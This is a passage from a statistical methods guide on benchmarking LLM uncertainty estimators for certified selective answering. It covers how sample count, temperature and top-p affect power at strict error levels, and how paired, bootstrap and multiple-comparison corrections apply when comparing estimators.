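Power jumps from zero to nearly one as $k$ grows, and the jump comes at a larger $k$ when the error level is stricter. The error rate in the unanimous block falls and then rises again. It rises because by $k=40$ more than half of the right answers have at least one dissenting sample and so leave the block, while the ten permanent errors stay in it. The rule succeeds at $k=40$ because it accepts answers with up to three dissenting samples, which admits almost all the right answers and only about 3 of the 100 errors that the model repeats 80% of the time.

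In this example, a 2% error limit can be met with ten permanent errors but not with 20, because the error rate could not fall below $20/820=2.4\%$ however many samples were drawn. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) suggests that such errors can be common. More than 68% of one class of confident errors by instruction-tuned models persisted through ten resamplings. If that means all ten samples repeated the error, and every error was equally likely to be repeated, each sample would repeat it about 96% of the time. Among answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

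An evaluator can check for persistent errors with little compute by drawing fifteen more samples for only those pilot-set questions where the answers were unanimous but wrong at $k=5$. If most of them stay unanimous, the compute is better used for a different kind of score than for more samples.

### The sample-size experiment in *LEC*

In *LEC*, Wang and colleagues measured how power depends on $k$ for LLaMA-3.1-70B. They used 8,000 TriviaQA questions, 500 random splits into equal halves, and samples drawn at temperature 1. Their calibration rule lacks a valid finite-sample guarantee, but they used the same rule for every value of $k$.

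| Score | $k$ | Power at $\alpha=0.02$ | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Observed error at $\alpha=0.02$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.757 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 1.57% | 0.801 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.867 | 0.949 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.93% | 0.825 |
| Semantic entropy | 15 | 0.890 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 1.97% | 0.838 |
| Semantic entropy | 20 | 0.893 | 0.955 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 1.98% | 0.840 |
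| EigV | 5 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.98% | 0.867 |
| EigV | 10 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.99% | 0.882 |
| EigV | 15 | 0.943 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.98% | 0.885 |
| EigV | 20 | 0.944 | 0.983 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.99% | 0.887 |

Going from five samples to ten raises the power of semantic entropy by 11 points at $\alpha=0.02$, under 2 points at 0.03 and 0.1 points at 0.05. EigV gains half a point at 0.02. The difference between the two estimators is hard to see in AUROC, which rises by 0.024 for semantic entropy and 0.015 for EigV.

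The observed errors suggest that ties are the reason. EigV's graded similarities produce few ties, so the rule's error can come close to the 2% limit at every $k$. With semantic entropy and five samples, the average error is only 1.57%, because the next threshold would accept a whole block of tied answers.

The published averages are enough for a rough reconstruction. The model gets about 4.75% of answers wrong, so a test half contains about 3,810 right answers and 190 wrong ones. At $\alpha=0.02$ the rule accepts about 2,885 right and 46 wrong, and at 0.03 it accepts 3,553 right and 97 wrong. If these are neighbouring thresholds, the block between them contains 668 right answers and 51 wrong ones, and accepting it raises the error to 2.7%. Treating the thresholds at the four error levels as the boundaries of four blocks gives an AUROC of 0.79, close to the reported 0.80, so blocks about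 this coarse fit the data well.

If the rule could accept a random third of the middle block, the error would reach 1.98% and power would rise from 0.757 to about 0.81. On this reconstruction, roughly half of the gain from doubling the samples comes from finer resolution and half from a better ranking. By $k=15$ the rule uses its full error allowance with semantic entropy too, so the remaining five-point gap to EigV must come from how the two scores rank the answers.

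A stricter calibration rule would probably make five samples look much worse. At $\alpha=0.02$, the Clopper–Pearson bound with a list of 100 thresholds allows only about 34 errors among 2,931 accepted answers, but these answers contain 46 on average. If they are the answers on which all five samples agree, no lower threshold exists, and semantic entropy with five samples would have a power close to zero instead of 0.757. With a score that has few ties, the rule could still accept a smaller and more accurate group of answers.

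### Breaking ties

An evaluator can split blocks of tied answers without drawing more samples by adding a tiny random number to each score. The certificate still holds if the system draws this number independently for every question, both in calibration and in use. But users would then see some answers and not others for reasons unrelated to quality. Random tie-breaking also doesn't help if the lowest block is too inaccurate, since a random part of it has the same error rate as the whole.

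Breaking ties with a second score that is related to correctness can do better. The model's stated confidence or an average similarity could order the answers within each block. The evaluator has to choose the tie-breaker before looking at the calibration labels, and should report the result as a combined estimator, because the entropy score alone did not produce it.

### Why *COIN* found little loss

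In *COIN*, Wang and colleagues also reduced the number of samples, using LLaMA-3.1-8B and 100 random splits, and concluded that this had little effect. On CommonsenseQA, they reduced it from 20 to 10 and report no significant drop in power between 20 and 14 at $\alpha=0.15$, and stable power at higher levels of $\alpha$. On TriviaQA, they reduced it from 10 to 5 and report no effect at any level they evaluated.

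The conclusions probably differ mainly because of the error levels. The *LEC* experiment covers 0.02 to 0.05, while *COIN* elsewhere calls 0.11 a low level. The number of samples also matters little in *LEC* at looser limits, where using five samples loses at most one point of power at 0.04 and 0.05. The CommonsenseQA result is also less reassuring than it looks, because the statement about $\alpha=0.15$ covers sample counts only down to 14, although the experiment went down to 10.

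*COIN* also used a smaller model than the other experiment and only about 1,000 calibration questions on TriviaQA, so it had little chance of certifying anything near 2%. It counts power as zero for splits whose error exceeds $\alpha$, which adds noise that could hide a small effect.

Studies that measure only AUROC tend to agree with *COIN*. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) varied the number of samples from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions. AUROC stayed largely stable, while calibration (how closely confidence matches the frequency of correct answers) improved up to about ten samples. This supports using ten samples for that paper's purposes, but it does not show how many are needed at a 2% error level.

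### What temperature does to agreement

A language model assigns a raw score, or logit, to each possible next token and converts the logits $l_i$ to probabilities. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) sets out the standard formula, in which every logit is divided by the temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

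where $p_i$ is the probability at $T=1$. Low temperatures concentrate the samples on the likeliest token and high ones spread them out.

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% at $T=1$ and a single alternative has the other 20%. The answer's probability becomes $0.64/(0.64+0.04)=94\%$ at $T=0.5$ and 72% at $T=1.5$. The chance that five samples all give this answer is 0.33 at $T=1$, 0.74 at $T=0.5$ and 0.19 at $T=1.5$. If the answer is wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles its chance of entering the most trusted block.

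The result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. If four alternatives have 5% each, the 80% answer rises to 98% at $T=0.5$ and falls to 61% at $T=1.5$. Temperature can therefore change which of two questions has more agreement, even with unlimited samples. Suppose one question has an 80% answer and a single alternative, and another has a 75% answer and five alternatives at 5% each. The first has more agreement at $T=1$ (80% against 75%), but the second has more at $T=0.5$ (98% against 94%).

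In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, temperature matters most when samples are few. If every answer has one token and one alternative, the power at $\alpha=0.05$ is:

| Temperature | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Raising the temperature makes the samples more likely to expose an unstable error, which partly makes up for a small $k$. It doesn't help when the alternatives to an answer have zero probability. In longer answers the model applies the temperature at every token, so a high setting also produces odd wording, tangents and mistakes on questions the model would otherwise answer reliably. The idealised example leaves out these effects.

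### Top-p sampling and the displayed answer

Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a cutoff, then rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff to 0.9 in *LEC*. At $T=1$, any one-token answer with a probability of at least 90% then becomes the only possible sample. If a wrong answer has a probability of 91%, twenty draws without the cutoff would all return it with probability 0.15. With the cutoff, they always return it, so drawing more samples can't reveal the error. This could partly explain why power with semantic entropy levels off after 15 samples in their experiment.

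Temperature and top-p interact. Suppose the software applies the temperature first, as is common, and there are only two possible answers. With a top-p cutoff of 0.9, the samples are then unanimous whenever the likelier answer's probability before temperature scaling is above 75% at $T=0.5$, 90% at $T=1$, or about 96% at $T=1.5$. An evaluator who wants the samples to expose disagreement should set top-p to 1 where the interface allows it, or at least include it in the tuning. A description of the sampling that gives the temperature but not the top-p value is incomplete.

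*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) notes that systems usually generate the displayed answer at a much lower temperature than the samples. Keeping the two temperatures separate makes tuning easier to interpret. If only the samples' temperature changes, the displayed answers, their labels and the base error rate stay the same, so any change in power comes from the score. If the system displays the majority answer among the samples, changing $k$ or $T$ can also change which displayed answers are right, and therefore the total number of right answers. Power is the share of that total that the rule accepts, and a setting could raise the share while lowering the number accepted, so the evaluator should compare the numbers.

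### Studies that vary the temperature

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test more than one temperature, and no single value is best across them. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried five settings from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally reduced the share of questions whose samples formed a single cluster, as the formula predicts, but did not consistently improve AUROC. The paper's explanation is that added diversity can expose alternative meanings but can also be unrelated to whether the answer is wrong, so the best setting depends on the dataset.

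*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) found that hallucination detection with Mistral-7B generally worked best at sampling temperatures between about 0.5 and 1.0 and much worse at the extremes, although a method that asks the model to check its own answer held up relatively well there.

The best temperature also depends on the estimator. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports these AUROCs for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA:

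| Score | $T=0.6$ | $T=0.8$ | $T=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of Uncertainty | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.870 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.782 |

SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples, scores lower than Degree of Uncertainty at temperature 0.6 and higher at 1.0. The differences are small, but the ranking of the two methods in a benchmark with one fixed temperature would depend on which of these was used. After fine-tuning with DoRA, Degree of Uncertainty did best at 0.6 (0.892) and worst at 1.0 (0.874), the reverse of its pattern on the original model. A temperature tuned for one version of a model may therefore be a poor choice for the next.

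Temperature studies with few questions can also mislead. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) checks whether entropy falls steadily through a chain of reasoning. Across 300 questions, answers with a steady fall were more accurate than the others by 23.1, 16.6 and 21.9 percentage points at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With groups of this size, each gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the dip at 0.5 is probably noise.

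These experiments report AUROC or differences in accuracy, and none measures how many right answers a certified rule accepts. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) stress-tests decoding entropy and provides statistical guarantees, but the guarantees concern sets of typical responses, and the paper reports coverage and the size of the threshold instead of power. *LEC* reports power but keeps the temperature at 1. The case for tuning temperature at strict error levels therefore rests on the arithmetic of agreement and on indirect evidence, and an evaluator can't safely adopt a temperature recommended by the AUROC studies.

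### Comparing estimators at equal cost

Giving every estimator the same $k$ is convenient, but it doesn't show which one accepts the most right answers on a fixed budget. In the *LEC* experiment, EigV with five samples has a power of 0.936 at $\alpha=0.02$, while semantic entropy with twenty has 0.893. At these sample counts, EigV needs 20 entailment checks per question and semantic entropy needs at least 38. A comparison at $k=20$ alone would miss that EigV can achieve higher power with fewer samples and checks.

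Stated confidence makes the choice of budget more important still. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives average AUROCs over three models on psychology questions:

| Score | 1 response | 2 responses | 5 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.729 | 0.737 |
| Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Both combined | – | 0.755 | 0.777 | 0.786 |

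Agreement needs five responses to overtake the confidence stated in a single one. Combining agreement with stated confidence works better with two responses than agreement alone does with eight, though not in every case. On law questions with the model gpt-oss-20b, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.663 with two responses, and agreement reached 0.666 with eight. The combination has another advantage at strict error levels. Two responses can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves a very large group of answers tied, and the stated confidence separates them.

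The compute total should include everything a deployed system would need: the displayed answer, the extra samples, their length in tokens and any entailment checks. Temperature also affects compute for some methods. *Decoding Memories* (2025) speeds up sampling by reusing parts of earlier responses, which works better at low temperatures, and uses 0.8 as a compromise. An evaluator with only a text interface usually can't use this speedup.

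A system can also use fewer samples overall by drawing more for some questions than for others. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues study how to allocate queries across questions when the average number is fixed. Their policy keeps sampling a question as long as another draw substantially reduces the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer has not appeared yet. They build sets of candidate answers, so their results don't apply directly to a rule that accepts or rejects one answer.

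A simpler way for an acceptance rule to save samples is to stop once the decision is certain, which changes no decisions. If the certified threshold allows one disagreement in twenty samples, the system can stop at the second disagreement and abstain. A question on which 40% of samples disagree then needs about five samples on average instead of twenty. The certificate still holds because the system accepts exactly the same answers. Policies that change the score, such as drawing more samples only for doubtful questions, have to run identically during calibration and use, and a fair comparison gives them the same average compute.

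### Setting both values and calibrating again

Choosing $k$ and $T$ counts as training, so the evaluator should tune them for each estimator on a pilot set that shares no questions with the calibration or test set.

1. Draw twenty samples per pilot question at a few temperatures, for example 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Subsets of the twenty give the scores for smaller $k$, and four separate groups of five show how much the results at $k=5$ vary by chance. Each new temperature needs new samples.
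2. For each estimator and budget, find the values of $k$ and $T$ that accept the most right pilot answers at the target error level. A small pilot set can seldom certify a strict level, so use the observed error here, with a limit somewhat below $\alpha$ to allow for the margin that calibration will need.
3. Give every estimator the same settings to choose from. If they choose different temperatures, they can no longer share samples, so report a comparison at one common setting as well.
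4. Fix the choices, draw samples for the calibration and test questions, and run the certified comparison. Report the size and error rate of the lowest tied block along with $k$, $T$ and top-p.

Changing $k$, the temperature, top-p or the entailment model after calibration requires calibrating again. An entropy threshold of 0.35 accepts only unanimous answers at $k=5$, but it also accepts 9–1 splits at $k=10$ and 18–2 splits at $k=20$. If the model gives the same wrong answer on 80% of draws and a single alternative on the rest, the rule accepts the wrong answer about 33% of the time at $k=5$, 38% at $k=10$ and 21% at $k=20$, so a certificate for one sample count doesn't cover another.

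Entropy estimated from few samples is also too low on average. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) illustrates this with a model that gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%. The true entropy is 0.50, but estimates from five samples average 0.38. When answers vary a lot, the estimate can rise substantially as samples are added. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025), the estimated entropy of GPT-4o's programs for 175 coding problems rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with thirty.

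The threshold still needs recalibrating when the number of samples $k$ changes, even if the entropy is divided by $\ln k$, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* does to make it comparable across sample counts. Values near zero, where a strict threshold lies, still change with $k$. If all samples but one agree, the normalised entropy is 0.31 at $k=5$, 0.14 at $k=10$ and 0.07 at $k=20$.

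## Running the comparison and judging whether a difference is real

A gap of a few points in power can come from the estimators' scores, but also from the questions in the dataset, the random samples or a lucky calibration set. Using the same questions, samples and calibration set for every estimator removes part of this noise, and the evaluator has to measure the rest.

### Freezing, caching and splitting

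The evaluator fixes the model version, prompts, decoding settings, entailment model and correctness checker, then generates everything once and caches it. For each question, the cache holds the displayed answer, its correctness label and the extra samples in the order the model produced them. All estimators read from this cache, so none benefits from easier questions or more favorable samples.

Every estimator also needs a score for every question. If a parser can't find a stated confidence in some responses, dropping those questions gives that estimator a different test set. It is better to give those questions the highest uncertainty score, since a deployed system should abstain when it has no score. Sometimes a method can't run on part of the data. *Pinocchio* (2026), a study of fast black-box uncertainty estimates, has two sampling baselines that ran on only 1,376 of its 1,953 test examples,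 and it leaves both baselines out of its significance tests for the full set.

The labelled questions are split into three parts. The tuning part is used to set the sample count, temperature, tie-breakers and list of candidate thresholds, the calibration part to choose a threshold from that list, and the test part to measure power. Duplicate questions must stay in the same part. Terven and colleagues selected their test questions with a fixed hash, after excluding any whose ID or normalised text had appeared in earlier partitions. Hashing the normalised text keeps questions with the same normalised text together and makes the split reproducible.

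There is little evidence on how to divide questions between calibration and test. Dong and Shinnou cut the calibration share from 50% to 10% on CommonsenseQA with a 10% error level, and between 91.9% and 92.9% of accepted answers were still right. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a valid rule should stay above 90% at any calibration size. A smaller calibration set reduces power, which they don't report for this experiment.

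All estimators then go through the same calibration rule. The examples below use the Clopper–Pearson bound, either at a single threshold or at 100 preset thresholds, each tested at $\delta/100$.

### How many labels to collect

Suppose a threshold accepts $m$ calibration answers, its true error is $r$, and the rule allows at most $c$ errors. It passes with probability

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{m}{i}r^i(1-r)^{m-i},$$

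which is `scipy.stats.binom.cdf(c, m, r)` in Python. For $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$ the exact values are:

| Accepted calibration answers | Thresholds on the list | Errors allowed | Passes if true error is 2% | 3% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 4 | 63% | 28% | 10% |
| 200 | 100 | 1 | 9% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 38 | over 99.9% | 94% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 28 | 97% | 40% | 3% |

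All of these thresholds are safe, so every failure is a loss of power caused by too few labels. If the rule has a list of thresholds and one fails, it can use a more cautious one that passes. With 200 accepted answers, though, there may be no such threshold.

To have an 80% chance of certifying a threshold with a true error of 3%, the evaluator needs about 650 accepted answers when testing a single threshold and about 1,800 when testing a list of 100. If the threshold accepts half of all answers, the evaluator needs twice as many calibration labels, about 1,300 for the single threshold and 3,600 for the list. The pilot sample roughly estimates both the acceptance rate and the true error.

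### A paired test with the thresholds held fixed

Take a dataset of 5,000 questions, with 3,750 for calibration and 1,250 for testing, and a model that gets 1,000 of the test questions right. Two estimators, A and B, each have a certified threshold at $\alpha=0.05$. The 1,000 right answers divide as follows:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 535 | 90 |
| A rejects | 45 | 330 |

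A's power is 62.5% and B's is 58.0%. The 865 answers that the two rules treat alike contribute nothing to the difference, which comes entirely from the 90 that only A accepts and the 45 that only B accepts. If $b$ and $c$ are these two counts and $C$ is the number of right answers, the difference is $(b-c)/C$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{C}\,}.$$

Here the difference is 4.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, so the 95% interval runs from 2.2 to 6.8. Treating the two powers as independent measurements would give a standard error of 2.2 and an interval from 0.2 to 8.8.

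*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models and calls the gain in precision "free". The gain should be larger when comparing two estimators, because they share the displayed answers and labels as well as the questions. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares uncertainty scores on the same responses, and pairing narrows its intervals on CoQA by roughly half, about as much as in this example.

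Pairing also reduces the number of test questions needed. If 13.5% of right answers are accepted by only one of the two rules, the evaluator needs about 2,600 right answers for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, compared with about 9,400 without pairing.

If several questions share a passage, their outcomes are related and the formula above gives too small a standard error. Miller's remedy is to add up the differences within each group before squaring. With $d_i$ equal to 1 if only A accepts right answer $i$, $-1$ if only B does and 0 otherwise, the standard error becomes

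$$\frac{1}{C}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for groups tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, where each passage has three or four questions, it rose by only 10%.

### How much the thresholds themselves vary

The paired test treats both thresholds as fixed, so it tests only which of these two rules accepts more right answers. A benchmark is usually meant to compare the estimators themselves, and a different calibration set would have produced different thresholds.

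By a rough calculation, A's power varies by about two points from one calibration set to the next. At its threshold, A accepts about 1,940 calibration answers, of which 66 are wrong, the most the rule allows. The number of errors varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 8. If 15% of the answers near the threshold are wrong, rejecting one more answer removes 0.15 errors on average but also lowers the number of errors allowed by about 0.04. Offsetting 8 extra errors therefore means rejecting about 75 more answers. Around 64 of those are right, which is about 2% of the 3,000 right answers in the calibration set.

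That is more than the paired standard error of 1.2, but some of it cancels because the same errors affect both estimators. If the effects on the two estimators have a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference rises to about 2.0 and the interval widens to between 0.6 and 8.4. A is still ahead, but much less clearly.

The same arithmetic works on published results. *LEC* (Wang et al.) reports powers of 0.867 for semantic entropy and 0.941 for EigV at $\alpha=0.02$, using LLaMA-3.1-70B and ten samples. The change in power between $\alpha=0.02$ and 0.03 implies that roughly 13% of answers near the threshold are wrong for semantic entropy and 22% for EigV. At those rates, uncertainty in the threshold adds about 1.7 points of variation to the power of semantic entropy and 0.9 to that of EigV. The standard error of the difference is about 2 points even without pairing, so the 7.4-point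 gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the 0.3-point gap for semantic entropy between 15 samples (0.890) and 20 samples (0.893).

Terven and colleagues also held their fitted calibrators fixed when they computed intervals, and they state this as a limitation.

### Why random re-splits understate the uncertainty

The usual way to let the thresholds vary is to split the dataset at random 100 or 500 times, recalibrate each time, and report the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation reflects the effect of the split but not the choice of questions, since every split draws on the same ones.

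The standard deviation across random half splits of a dataset is too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$ as a measure of how much a single test on new questions would vary. Suppose a rule is fixed and its outcome on one question has variance $v$. If the dataset has $n$ questions, the rule's average outcome on a random half has variance $v/n$ across splits, while its average on $n/2$ new questions would have variance $2v/n$. The variance across splits is smaller because every half is drawn from the same $n$ questions.

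Dong and Shinnou's results fit this. At $\alpha=0.25$ on CommonsenseQA, their rule accepts every answer from Qwen2.5-7B, and the test error is 21.1% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The counts in *LEC* imply a total of about 10,000 questions. If Dong and Shinnou used the same questions, re-splitting them should give a standard deviation of 0.41 points, while fresh test sets of 5,000 questions would give 0.58.

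The error is much larger if someone divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of splits, as one would for independent measurements. That figure shrinks towards zero as the number of splits grows, although nobody has collected any more data. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, give the variance of an average over $R$ splits, following Nadeau and Bengio:

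$$\frac{1}{R}\,\sigma^2+\frac{R-1}{R}\,\tau .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single split's result over fresh datasets, and $\tau$ is the covariance between the results of two splits of the same dataset. Adding splits shrinks the first term toward zero but does not reduce $\tau$.

Nadeau and Bengio's corrected standard error for a paired difference is $s\sqrt{1/R+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{cal}}}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference across splits and $n_{\text{cal}}$ replaces the training-set size in their formula. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 50 splits, a mean difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The naive test gives $p=0.000055$. With nine times as much training data as test data, the corrected test gives $p=0.091$. With equal halves, as in most of the selective-answering papers, the mean difference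 would be only 0.6 standard errors.

For equal halves and many splits, the corrected standard error is about $s$. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of about 10 for 100 splits and 22 for 500. The correction is an approximation, and it works poorly when calibration fails on some splits, because power is then zero on those splits and high on the others.

Averaging over splits is still worthwhile because the result no longer depends on one lucky or unlucky split. Eve and colleagues found that extra splits kept helping beyond the point the approximation predicts, but they retrained models on each split. With a fixed threshold, averaging over splits into equal halves can at best halve the variance of a single split, which matches the precision of testing on every question.

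*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) divides the variance exactly into a part from sampling the data and a part from the random splits. The second part arises when some questions get more weight than others. If the halves are equal in size, an evaluator can avoid most of it by using each split twice, with the calibration and test halves swapped the second time, so that every question is used equally often for calibration and testing.

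### Resampling questions and redrawing generations

A bootstrap that repeats the calibration inside each round gives a more realistic interval. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages but allows for it with complicated estimators, and power after calibration is one. The steps are:

1. From the calibration and test questions together, draw as many questions as there are, with replacement. Each brings along its displayed answer, its label and all its scores. Where questions share a passage, draw whole passages.
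2. Split the drawn questions at random, keeping all copies of a question (or passage) on the same side. Calibrate every estimator, measure its power, count failures as zero, and average over 20 such splits.
3. Record the difference between the two estimators' averages.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the differences.

This needs little computation because nothing has to be generated again. The interval is approximate because the repeated questions make each calibration set somewhat noisier than a real one. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, handles ordinary paired and grouped comparisons, but to estimate statistical power the evaluator has to repeat the calibration in every iteration.

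The extra samples are a second source of chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model's varying answers to one question. Rerunning a benchmark on the same questions shows only prediction noise. Re-splitting cached answers shows neither in full, and Bourigault and colleagues acknowledge that their 20 partitions reuse the same generated answers.

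The bootstrap over questions covers both kinds, even with one set of samples per question, because the model sampled independently for each question. It doesn't cover variation in something all the questions share, such as a trained component. Terven and colleagues therefore resampled their three training seeds as well as the questions. Their learned selector improved their utility measure by 0.018, with a 99% interval from 0.010 to 0.026. Changing the reward in another of their training methods improved it by 0.036, but the result ranged from $-0.019$ to $+0.075$ across seeds, and the interval included zero.

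Redrawing the samples shows how much of the uncertainty comes from generation. A simple check is to draw two separate sets of ten samples for each question and compute the same estimator from each. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, comparing two samples from one model, where the true effect is zero. If EigV's power differs by two points between the two sets, a two-point lead over another estimator deserves little trust. The check somewhat overstates the noise in a comparison, because two estimators computed from the same samples share part of that noise.

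If generation noise is large, the evaluator can reduce it by measuring power on several sets of samples and averaging the results. Pooling all the samples into one score would instead produce a different estimator with a larger $k$. Wang's example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, suggests how much averaging can help. For a significant result, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent differences for uncertainty estimators.

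To claim that two estimators are equally good, the evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, say two points, and find that the whole interval for their difference lies within that margin of zero. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to show this.

### The cost of picking the winner

With $\delta=0.05$, each estimator's certificate is wrong at most 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of four is wrong can reach 20%. This does little harm in a table that reports each estimator separately. It matters when someone deploys the estimator that accepted the most answers, because a lucky calibration set increases both the number of answers an estimator accepts and its chance of being chosen.

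Conformal selection, like conformal alignment, accepts items by comparing them with labelled ones. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) explains that the method's standard guarantee does not cover a score chosen by how many items it selects. According to *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency* (2025), one method that reuses the chosen model without adjustment can substantially exceed its error target in finite samples.

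An evaluator can pay for the choice by correcting for every combination of score and threshold. For four scores with 20 thresholds each, this means testing at $\delta/80$. At $\alpha=0.02$, the smallest error-free block that can pass is:

| What the calibration data have to decide | Level of each test | Answers needed with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one score and one threshold, fixed in advance | $\delta$ | 149 |
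| The threshold, from a list of 20 | $\delta/20$ | 297 |
| The score and the threshold, from 4 lists of 20 | $\delta/80$ | 366 |
| The same, with one fixed sequence per score | $\delta/4$ | 217 |

Most of the increase comes from the 20 thresholds, and choosing among four scores adds only 69 answers. The last row uses the multi-start version of fixed-sequence testing from *Learn then Test*. Each score gets a quarter of $\delta$ and its own preset sequence of thresholds, which is tested until the first failure.

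Calibrating on fresh data avoids the correction here too, as it did when Bourigault and colleagues chose their cutoffs on separate questions, and 149 error-free answers are again enough. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) describes a related scheme that orders the candidates using one part of the calibration data and tests them on the other. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses three samples, with a pilot for provisional calibration, a second for choosing the score and a third for the final calibration.

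The winner's measured power is also too high on average. If four estimators are equally good, each with a standard error of 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.7 between their results, the best result exceeds its true value by an average of about 0.8 points. With twenty estimators, the average excess is about 1.5 points. Measuring the winner again on questions not used to choose it removes this bias.

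Significance tests also need a correction for multiple comparisons. Four estimators form six pairs, so keeping the overall chance of a false positive at 5% requires a difference of 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. Naming one reference estimator in advance leaves three comparisons and lowers the requirement to 2.39. Terven and colleagues planned five comparisons and used 99% intervals for the same reason. *Attention-Path Fragility* fixed semantic entropy as its reference before running the test. The top variant of its own score then won in six of twelve settings, lost in two and tied in four. If that variant was chosen on the same data, its results are still subject to selection bias.

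### A model results table

The figures below are invented, and extend the example of A and B with a weaker estimator, C.

| Estimator | Power, all splits (95% interval) | Difference from B (95% interval) | Feasibility rate | Acceptance rate, all splits | Accepted-answer error, feasible splits | Feasible splits with error above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% (58.6 to 66.4) | +4.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 100% | 51.8% | 3.4% | 2% |
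| B (reference) | 58.0% (54.1 to 61.9) | – | 100% | 48.0% | 3.3% | 2% |
| C | 9.6% (0 to 22) | −48.4 (−57 to −36) | 40% | 7.9% | 2.5% | 4% |

A note under the table should give everything needed to repeat the calculation. In this case it would read: "We used one model version, generating the displayed answers at temperature 0.1 and ten samples at temperature 1 with top-p 1. The base error rate was 20%. We set $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$ and used the Clopper–Pearson bound with 100 preset thresholds per estimator, testing each at $\delta/100$. We used 1,000 questions for tuning and randomly split 5,000 others 100 times into 3,750 for calibration and 1,250 for testing. We computed intervals from 1,000 resamples of whole questions, with recalibration. We named B as the reference in advance."

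The table needs a column for paired differences because the intervals for A and B overlap even though the difference between them is clear. The interval for the paired difference is narrower than the one from 0.6 to 8.4 above because averaging over splits uses all 5,000 questions for testing.

### Checklist for reading someone else's table

- **Shared material.** All estimators should use the same questions, displayed answers and labels, and either the same samples or the same budget.
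- **Tuning.** Sample counts, temperatures and cutoffs should come from questions outside the calibration and test sets, and every estimator should have had the same chance to be tuned.
- **The certificate.** Look for the bound, $\delta$, the number of thresholds and the correction for trying them. If the rule scans every observed score at the full $\delta$, the results may still rank the estimators, but the guarantee doesn't hold.
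- **Labels.** Multiply the number of calibration questions by the acceptance rate. If the result is close to the smallest error-free block that can pass, a zero may only mean that there were too few labels.
- **Failures.** Check whether the average power includes splits where calibration failed. If it doesn't, multiply it by the feasibility rate.
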